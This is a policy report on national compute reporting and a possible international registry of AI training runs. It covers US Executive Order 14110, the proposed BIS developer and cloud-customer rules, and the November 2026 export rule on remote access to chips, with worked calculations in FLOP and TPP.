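# National compute reporting by host states and an international registry of AI training runs

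## What a training-run registry would record and who could report it

Compute reporting means that governments require companies to disclose facts about the computing power behind artificial intelligence. Depending on the country, the reports cover the companies that train large AI models, the customers who rent computing power, or the specialised chips in data centers. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Governments that collect these reports, or plan to, have different reasons. The European Union wants to find models that could do harm on a large scale, while the United States wants to stop companies based in China from renting American chips abroad.

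No international registry of large training runs exists, and Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that international proposals in this field were still concepts or in early negotiation. A host state, the country where a data center is located, can nevertheless require companies on its territory to report. Whether these national reports could be combined into one registry depends on what each report contains and which company files it.

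### How to measure a training run

Regulators state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) that the computers perform. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares total operations to the distance a car travels. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, confuse the two quantities when they describe the EU's threshold of 10^25 as a number of operations per second, a speed far beyond any existing computer.

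A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a rule applies. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training job achieves 35% of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, each chip completes about 3 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 3.3 million chip-days, or 66 days on 50,000 chips.

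Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the same run would use about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That is 5.4 million chip-days, which fits only if each chip peaks at roughly 0.63 × 10^15 operations a second. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour. At that price, 3.3 million chip-days would cost about $143 million, so their figure implies chips working at around 70% of peak. The developer knows its real utilization, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and days could misjudge the run's compute by a factor of two or three.

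Developers and governments also disagree about what to count. No agreed standard for measuring training compute existed when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts the computation used for later refinement and for generating synthetic training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting pre-training alone, partly because refinement usually added only about 1%, but developers have since put much more computation into the later stages. Two national registries could therefore record different compute totals for the same model, even if both were accurate by their own rules.

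Export-control officials use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses TPP to sort individual chips. Its October 2023 rules covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). In January 2026, BIS set a TPP ceiling of 21,000, along with a limit on memory bandwidth, for chips that exporters could send to China after case-by-case review.

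TPP can also be summed across chips to measure the capacity of a whole data center. A US rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12 million TPP. TechCrunch equated this with the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, a figure that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the worked example's assumptions, those chips would take about twelve years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. A list of customers above the TPP limit would therefore include many companies that have never come close to a training run of reportable size.

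### Three kinds of record

A **training-run record** contains the names of the developer and the model and the FLOP used to train it, preferably with dates and a place. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a longer entry that includes the model's size, the origin of its training data, the hardware, the security measures and the results of any safety tests. Developers would file it before releasing the model, and confirm or correct it twice a year. A registry of training runs would need reports earlier, since a developer may use a model internally and never release it.

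A regulator can infer a minimum amount of chip use from a run record. If a developer declares 10^26 FLOP, H100s ran for roughly 3.3 million chip-days, or other chips did the equivalent work. The record does not identify the owner of the chips unless the form has a field for it, and it does not cover other customers in the same building.

A **customer record** comes from a customer check, often called know-your-customer after the banking practice. It identifies a company that rents computing power and the company that ultimately owns it, and it may also show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues call the product of rented capacity and time a "compute budget". This is an upper bound on the computation the customer could have used for training with that provider. A customer with 50,000 H100s for 66 days could have completed one run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could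 also have trained several small models or spent the time answering users' questions with a finished one. A developer that rents from three providers appears in three records, and nobody can add up the amounts unless all three identify it in the same way.

A **chip inventory** is a record of which AI chips an operator or owner holds, how many, and where. It gives an upper limit on the computation a site can perform. On the same assumptions as before, 50,000 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for five runs at the 10^26 threshold. An inventory doesn't show which tenants use the chips or what they run on them.

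The registry would be useful mainly for comparison with other records, such as those of the chips at each site. If the declared runs at a site add up to more computation than its chips could have performed, at least one record is wrong. A total below the chips' capacity is only weak evidence of a hidden run, because companies also use chips to run finished models for the public. For a popular model, this can take far more computation in total than training did.

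### Which company knows which fact

| Party | What it does | What it normally knows | What it normally does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, on its own or rented chips | FLOP, purpose, data and test results of each run | Other customers at the same site |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computing power as a service | Customer's name, chips and hours billed, power draw, network traffic | Customer's code and data; its use of other providers |
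| Colocation operator | Supplies building, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips | Tenant's name, space and electricity use | What the chips compute, and often their exact type and number |
| Chip owner | Buys the chips and uses or leases them | Type, number and location; the lessee | Work that the lessee runs |
| Host state | Makes the law where the data center stands | What companies must report; customs and electricity records | Facts that nobody has a duty to report; activity abroad |

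Among outside parties, the cloud provider can best report how much compute a run used. Heim and colleagues reviewed the data that providers already hold. Customers can fake some personal and company details, but they can hardly alter the billing records of hardware and hours. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their service healthy, which probably lets them distinguish a large training run from other work. They cannot normally inspect code or data, so a government still depends on the developer to learn the purpose of a run.

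Colocation removes this source of information. The operator bills its tenant for space and electricity and has no commercial reason to count chip-hours. Electricity use gives only a rough idea of computation, and as Ansari notes in the hardware study, power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. If a host state imposes its reporting duty only on "data centers", the duty will in such cases fall on a company that does not have the information. Some lawmakers have recognized this problem. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the US rule of November 2026, the duty to obtain authorization when a data center's use changes can fall on the owner, the operator or another party that transfers the chips.

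The direct customer may also be a front for someone else. The same US rule covers customers who train models for companies in restricted countries, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A registry that recorded only the invoiced customer would attribute such runs to the wrong company, and possibly to the wrong country.

At the other extreme, one company may fill almost every role. Meta, for example, mainly uses its computing power itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a developer could not escape them by having no "customer". But one company would then write the run record, the customer record and the inventory, so agreement among the three would be weak evidence that they were accurate.

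### Why governments use computation as the trigger

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for choosing training compute as a measure. It tracks capability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and the errors it makes. It is easy to calculate. A developer cannot cut it without getting a weaker model, if the training method stays the same. Developers can estimate it before they begin, since they plan such expensive runs with care. Cloud providers can check it without seeing confidential material. It rises with cost, so rules based on it spare universities and small firms. Early estimates and outside checks matter most for a registry because they allow a government to learn of a run before the model exists, and from more than one source.

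Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training computation is only loosely connected to danger. It correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect.

The main objection is that capability per FLOP rises over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that the gain from better algorithms doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the lowest of these rates and in under seven months at the highest. Because the estimates differ so much, nobody can say how long a given threshold will stay meaningful. Barnett expects governance by computation to become infeasible at some point if the gains continue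 unabated, because small, unmonitored clusters of chips will be enough.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustration of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, and may take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons at length. Ansari still considers training-compute thresholds useful for a first screening, but not sufficient alone.

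Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and reply that a threshold is a filter for deciding which models to scrutinize. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that crosses the threshold should notify the regulator and test its model, and that the test results should largely determine its other obligations. A crude filter can still be useful, and governments can update it, though whether to raise or lower the threshold is less obvious than the objection suggests. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since they bring smaller firms over the threshold, and so is evidence that models of a given size pose little danger.

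Governments can also cover models by criteria other than training compute. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, used 10^24 FLOP in training, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as such because of its other properties. The drawback for a registry is that an official or an expert has to notice the model first, whereas a threshold requires the developer to report it.

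The reply seems sound for a single government that can amend its own rule, but it is weaker for an international registry. Unless participating states change their thresholds at about the same time, a lack of entries from one country may mean only that its threshold is higher.

### A registry is not verification

A registry is an official record of what companies declare, whether or not the declarations are true. Verification is how one party establishes that another's declarations are true and complete. Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction for cloud providers. A provider keeps records when it stores its billing data, reports when it passes some of that data to a government, and verifies when, for example, it checks a customer's claim to have trained several small models against the chips' actual use.

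Existing rules almost all cover training runs rather than national compute. In the hardware study, Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Bernabei and colleagues describe a possible international check, in which a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organisation that inspects nuclear facilities, would track the flow of chips and compare developers' declarations with the computation that took place. Finding undeclared runs is harder than checking declared ones, because a missing run leaves no entry to compare.

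States could create an international registry by two broad routes. On the domestic-first path, they align and link their existing national reporting rules. McKernon and colleagues favour this approach for models, with a registry in each country that remains compatible with international standards. On the treaty-first path, states first agree on international obligations, then create reports and inspections under them. Barnett sets out a plan in which states would ban training runs above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centers, track chip production and accept international verification of these measures.

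## The United States' proposed reports on training runs and cloud customers

In 2023 and 2024, the US government planned reporting requirements that would have given it records of training runs from developers, customer records from cloud providers, and a partial inventory of the largest chip clusters. It issued one executive order, proposed two rules under it, and collected one round of answers from developers. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and neither rule appears to have taken effect. The texts are still useful because they specify, field by field, what the government thought it could ask companies to report.

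### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). A dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks threatening national security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can apply that definition reliably before a model exists, so the order used the amount of computation as an interim test.

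Developers had to report if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Their reports had to cover:

- current and planned training;
- ownership of the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces;
- protection of the training process and the weights against theft or tampering;
- results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behavior.

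Any company, individual or organization that acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second and were connected by network links above 100 gigabits a second.

It takes about 100,000 H100s to reach that peak, so the run and cluster thresholds were a poor match. A developer could complete a 10^26-operation run in 66 days on 50,000 H100s, half the size of a reportable cluster. The government would have received the developer's account of such a run but no record of the chips to compare it with. The order also did not specify which number format to count. An H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so some owners could have counted the same site as above or below the threshold.

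The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS explained the connection to AI in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. BIS added that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models.

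On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use models. Companies that owned large clusters but trained no models of their own were apparently not surveyed. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies replied or whether any declared a run above 10^26 operations. There may have been few such runs to declare, since BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for runs and clusters.

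### The developer rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed replacing the one-time survey with a quarterly reporting requirement, and it took comments for a month.

The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons," meaning citizens, permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Whether a company had to report would therefore have depended more on where it was formed than on where its chips were. An American developer training a model in a Norwegian data center would have had to report the run, while a Norwegian company with no US entity generally would not have had to report a run on chips it rented in Virginia. If Norway had a similar rule for data centers on its territory, the American developer's run could appear twice in an international registry, and staff would need a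 common identifier to spot the duplicate.

Under the proposal, a company would have had to email BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 if it planned, within the next six months, to carry out a training run above 10^26 operations or to acquire or build a large cluster. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The six-month look-ahead was probably the most valuable part of the design for a registry, since the government would have learned about runs before they began.

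For seven quarters after reporting an activity, a company also had to confirm any quarter in which it had nothing new to report. This let BIS distinguish companies without large runs from those that had stopped answering, but it did not help with companies that had never reported.

BIS also raised the threshold network speed for a reportable cluster to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Governments exchanging records would need to agree on this rule, because otherwise their totals for the same run would differ by a factor of two. BIS proposed a separate survey for biological models.

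The proposal was much vaguer about what a report would contain. It listed topics for BIS's questions, repeating the order's list for developers, but did not prescribe fields for a run's total FLOP, dates, location or the chips used. BIS would have set the form later in its instructions. BIS estimated that reporting would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 had to report.

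Nearly all the information in each report would have come from the company it described. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, proposed a way to check that information in his comment to BIS, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024). He recommended that developers name the hardware they used, that data centers report the type and number of their chips, and that chipmakers report large purchases and the buyers' identity, so that BIS could compare the three accounts. He also wanted a confidential channel for employees, who may know that their company's report is misleading, and eventually security features on the chips to confirm their location and use. His proposal would have filled much of the gap in the BIS design, but it would have required many more companies to report.

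### The cloud-customer proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024, dealt with foreign customers, most of whom the later developer rule would not have covered. It applied to US companies that sell infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computing power on which customers run their own software. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president special powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

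The proposal combined two duties with different origins. The duty to identify customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any individual who exercised substantial control over a customer or owned at least 25% of it. The proposal set no minimum size and covered free trials. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run equivalent checks, and a US provider would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not running them.

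The duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110. A provider had to report to BIS within 15 days of a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, or within 15 days of learning of one. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to inform its US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The text of the regulation listed the following information about the run:

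- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- the model of the main AI chips;
- the security of the trained weights, and any serious breaches in the previous four years.

The report would also have named the customer's ultimate owner, the country under whose laws the customer was organized, and the place from which the training request came. It would not have included the location of the data center or the number of chips. That is a large omission for a registry based on host states, because nobody could match a reported run to a site without asking the provider for more information.

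Under BIS's proposed rules, a US company that trained a model for a foreign client on its own machines in someone else's building would have to report, but the building's owner would not. A US company that invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in computing credits would also have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits for a covered model. "Knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty to report by choosing not to learn the facts. A civil penalty could reach twice the value of the transaction, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

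Two limits would have left considerable gaps in reporting. BIS was to set the technical conditions for a covered model later. Until then, the order's interim test required both a run above 10^26 operations and a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second. A provider would not have had to report a foreign customer training for 66 days on 50,000 H100s, because the run would have met the first condition but not the second. BIS also proposed to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, after several commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order.

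### The argument over customer checks

Shortly before Biden signed the 2023 order, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that cloud companies should identify their customers. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, which they thought would take business from American providers and encourage China to build its own capacity. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, but a seller cannot recall an exported chip. Identifying customers could also later support safety rules for American developers.

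Egan and Heim's scheme would have applied only above a threshold, initially about the computation used to train the leading models of 2023. Providers would have calculated each customer's total from their billing records. Nobody knows a customer's total until it has accumulated, but Egan and Heim argued that customers negotiate orders of this size with sales staff, and that most customers would fall either far below the threshold or well above it. For the rest, they suggested alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

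Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers, American or foreign, but reports to the government only on those that matched a "high-risk" profile. BIS instead proposed basic checks on every foreign customer and a report on every covered foreign run. Neither proposal would have given the government a complete list of the large runs on American clouds.

**Privacy.** Cloud companies offer customers confidentiality, and some have designed services in which they cannot see a customer's data. Relying on billing records largely answers the privacy objection, but it makes a customer's stated purpose hard to verify. Egan and Heim suggested using the way a customer's chips are networked as a clue. Commenters on a 2021 notice had asked BIS to respect European data-protection law. BIS replied only that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption.

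Most commenters in 2021 expected substantial costs. Egan and Heim argued that the burden would fall on a small number of rich companies. That seems right for their scheme, but it is a poor defense of the BIS version, which covered every US provider and reseller regardless of size. They also warned about the costs seen in banking, where one estimate put the worldwide cost of complying with financial-crime rules at $274 billion in 2022.

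A developer could evade reporting by dividing a project among accounts, shell companies or providers, much as some bank customers split their deposits because US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim pointed out that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections, which makes splitting less attractive. To detect it, providers could also compare customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common, although US competition law might restrict such cooperation.

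Egan and Heim conceded that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with lighter rules. They still favored starting with an American scheme, followed by agreements with allies and eventually an international body for compute controls. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported customer identification but advised BIS to delay the training-run reports until allies had adopted complementary rules.

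The disagreement depends on how easily a large customer could switch providers. Egan and Heim had some evidence for moving first, an estimate that US technology companies owned most of the world's data centers large enough for a major training run. But excluding foreign subsidiaries weakened that advantage, because a customer might have avoided a report by signing with the same American company's overseas subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller. Waiting for allies is also a problem, because each government can give the same reason for delay.

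### After the revocation

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a Georgetown database of AI laws and policies, describes the 2023 order as "now defunct". AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the developer rule as proposed and never finalized, though its copy of the rule dates from November 2024. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from an unofficial index of federal documents, shows no matching final version of the cloud rule. These secondary records make it likely that neither rule came into force, but they do not show whether BIS formally withdrew the proposals or left them unfinished.

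The revocation removed an instruction to the Commerce Department, but it did not repeal the underlying statutes. An earlier order had already given BIS powers under the Defense Production Act, and the duty to identify cloud customers came from Trump's own 2021 order. The administration could therefore have continued at least part of the work.

Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's goals as faster innovation and better security, with agencies working alongside the private sector. BIS has again addressed chip rental in its November 2026 export rule.

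In late 2026, the closest thing to an American registry is New York State's. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, requires developers of the most advanced models to register through a state portal by January 1, 2027, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The portal registers developers as companies, so it has no entries for individual training runs and does not cover data center operators.

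Existing and proposed federal reporting by data centers concerns their energy use and environmental effects, not their training runs or customers. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy-statistics agency, surveys their energy use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, a bill that would require AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency on their environmental effects. If each H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a 50-megawatt facility could hold some 36,000 of them and complete a 10^26-operation training run in about three months. The bill would thus cover sites of roughly the size needed for such a run. As of late November 2026 it had not passed.

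Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with advanced AI more directly. Its co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, so it could displace registration requirements such as New York's. It is uncertain whether Congress would replace them with a federal compute report.

### What the American designs offer a registry

| Field | September 2024 rule: developers and cluster owners | January 2024 proposal: cloud providers |
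|---|---|---|
| Company behind the run | The reporting company itself | Foreign customer and its ultimate owner |
| Size of the run | Whether it exceeds 10^26 operations; further detail left to BIS | Estimated number of operations |
| Timing | Plans for the next six months | Expected start and completion dates |
| Chips | Left to BIS | Main chip model, without the number |
| Site | Left to BIS, though the 2023 order required the location of large clusters | None; only where the request came from |
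| Safety tests | Red-team results | None |

An international registry could borrow from both columns by adding the site and the number of chips to the cloud providers' form. The government never tested the cloud form. In a one-time survey in January 2024, BIS collected from companies it selected the kind of information in the developers' column. The survey shows that a government can send such questions within three months, but it gives no public evidence on whether the answers were accurate or could have been checked.

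The order lasted less than 15 months. A final rule would probably have lasted longer, because an agency must normally propose a repeal and take comments before it removes a rule. BIS had almost nine months between the end of comments on the cloud proposal and the order's revocation, but it did not finalize the rule. A statute would have been more durable than a rule.

If another country had copied the American forms in 2024 and agreed to exchange reports, it would have received no new entries from the United States after January 2025, and the gap would have looked the same as an absence of large training runs. An international registry would therefore need to record when each country's reporting duties were in force, as well as the runs themselves.

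Even while the order was in force, the United States might not have been able to share developers' reports with an international registry. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose information collected under it unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The government could have kept the reports for its own use, but passing them to a foreign registry would have required such a determination or a new law.

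## The US export rule of November 2026

The federal proposals for training-run reports lapsed, but US export controls on AI chips still produce records. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended those controls to the companies that rent the chips. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it at once, while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

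Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips that they could not freely buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China. The new rule addresses both practices by requiring a license for large-scale rental to Chinese companies from foreign data centers and for shipments of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil.

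### The license duty for data centers

The rule adds Section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section concerns customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Before shipping chips to a data center, a supplier must answer four questions.

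1. **Does the rule cover the goods?** It covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. US export rules often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this allowance does not apply here. A server built abroad counts if it contains covered American chips.
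2. **Is the transaction an export, a reexport or a transfer?** A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer takes place within one foreign country. The duty therefore binds foreign resellers and operators as well as American exporters.
3. **Will the data center give customers from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP?** The access can be direct or through an intermediary.
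4. **Does the supplier know this?** Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as it did in the 2024 cloud proposal. BIS can also inform a company that a particular shipment needs a license.

If the answer to all four is yes, the supplier must apply for a license, and BIS decides case by case. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient that starting to serve restricted customers on this scale later would require one.

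The rule counts access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by placing 700 chips for the same Chinese customer in each of several linked buildings. A linked network could cross a border, for example between Singapore and Malaysia. Each host state would then see only part of the capacity that BIS counts, and no one could reconstruct the total unless both national records carried the same operator identifier.

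It is less clear whose access counts toward the 12 million. The National Law Review's earlier account describes access for "a company" from a restricted country, whereas Morrison Foerster and BIS's summary refer to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese customers each rented 200 H100s at the same site, they would exceed the limit only if their access were counted together. Morrison Foerster identifies how the total is calculated as a key issue for comments.

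The duty to get a license continues after delivery. A Malaysian operator might buy 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The operator would need a license for the rental even though the chips would not move, and even if it had bought them second-hand.

BIS gave operators that already served such customers above the limit 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is probably the most effective threat against a foreign operator with no American assets, since it will need more chips.

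The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers or posts to social media users. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover systems that include generative models and that it has its own reporting requirement. The reports could be useful to a registry because they would show BIS where Chinese companies use large clusters outside China, and a customer could move the same chips from recommendations to training.

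### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 chips. Their combined peak is 12 million divided by 16 bits, or 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations a second. At 35% of peak, as in the earlier example, they complete about 2.3 × 10^22 operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations would take 4,400 days, or twelve years, and more than four years even at full speed.

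The same chips could finish a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 14 months, and one the size of the protein model ESM3 in about six weeks. Renting them would cost about $12 million a year at the price Heim and Koessler used, $1.80 per H100-hour. They could also adapt an existing model or serve many users.

The low limit makes it harder to hide a large run. A customer who wanted 50,000 H100s without a license would have to spread them over at least 66 data centers, each below 12 million TPP, and the sites could not share the work without becoming "linked". If the limit were near the capacity needed for a frontier run, a developer could avoid the rule by dividing the work between two or three providers.

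TPP measures capacity at a given moment, so the length of the rental does not matter. A customer renting 800 H100s for one week exceeds the limit, while one renting 700 for ten years does not, although it could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations. A registry could learn from a license file that a Chinese developer had access to a certain amount of computing power in Johor, but the 12-million test does not require anyone to report how many operations went into a model, or when.

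### The customer checks

Suppliers usually know the data center they sell to but not its customers, and the rule makes them ask about those customers. BIS expects a supplier that claims it did not know of restricted use to obtain and keep records of the data center's customer checks, including whether persons from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the same duty.

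These checks go further than the license test as BIS summarizes it. If a company headquartered in Singapore has a Chinese minority shareholder but no ultimate parent elsewhere, its rentals would not count toward the 12 million, but the shareholder should still appear in the records. Jones Day reads the license duty more broadly, as covering companies that persons in restricted countries own or control. On that reading, the Singaporean company might be covered if the shareholder had control. A registry that recorded the parent's headquarters but not the other owners would omit information that suppliers have to collect anyway.

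BIS had already used customer checks this way in China. Its January 2026 rule for H200-class chips requires a Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The Business Times opinion article *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* argues that Singaporean buyers must now disclose information about downstream users that they may not easily have. It adds that some suppliers, including Nvidia, have reportedly paused or reduced shipments during their review, though the Singapore government has noted that this is unconfirmed.

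Most of these records stay with the companies. BIS sees them if a supplier includes them in a license application or if officials ask for them in an investigation. The most detailed records of who rents chips in Southeast Asia may therefore end up scattered across the compliance files of Nvidia, server makers and distributors, each using its own format.

### Shipment reports from five countries

The second main part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning the onward shipment of chips to forbidden destinations. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. The rule also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries, which is presumably why Holland & Knight's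 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates among the affected destinations, with an exception for preapproved companies.

In the five countries, this part of the rule requires no license if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets the reporting requirements in section 743.10. An American cloud company could thus install 50,000 H100s in its own Malaysian data center without a license, and BIS would learn of them through reports.

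To show that the exemption applies, a supplier must identify the shipment, the recipient and the recipient's ultimate parent. The type and number of chips and the address of the data center would be more useful to a registry. License applications already contain some of this information. The regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026 required applicants to state the total TPP of each item, calculated by adding up the TPP of its individual chips. The same paragraph mentioned country quotas from the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS may since have revised it.

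Together, the reports and applications give BIS in Washington a file on chip shipments covering five host states. The file records arrivals rather than the chips now on a site, so to work out current stocks BIS would have to subtract the chips that owners later resold or scrapped. BIS can follow some resales, because a Singaporean company that sells covered chips within the five countries needs its own license unless the American exemption applies. The file also omits chips that reached Malaysia before the duties began in November 2026, unless somebody resells them or an operator applies for a license to keep serving Chinese customers. A registry that relied on the file would therefore start without a full count of the chips already in place.

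### The rule it replaced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule divided countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners, the third contained Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and the second contained all other countries. Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, the size of the cluster in the first worked example.

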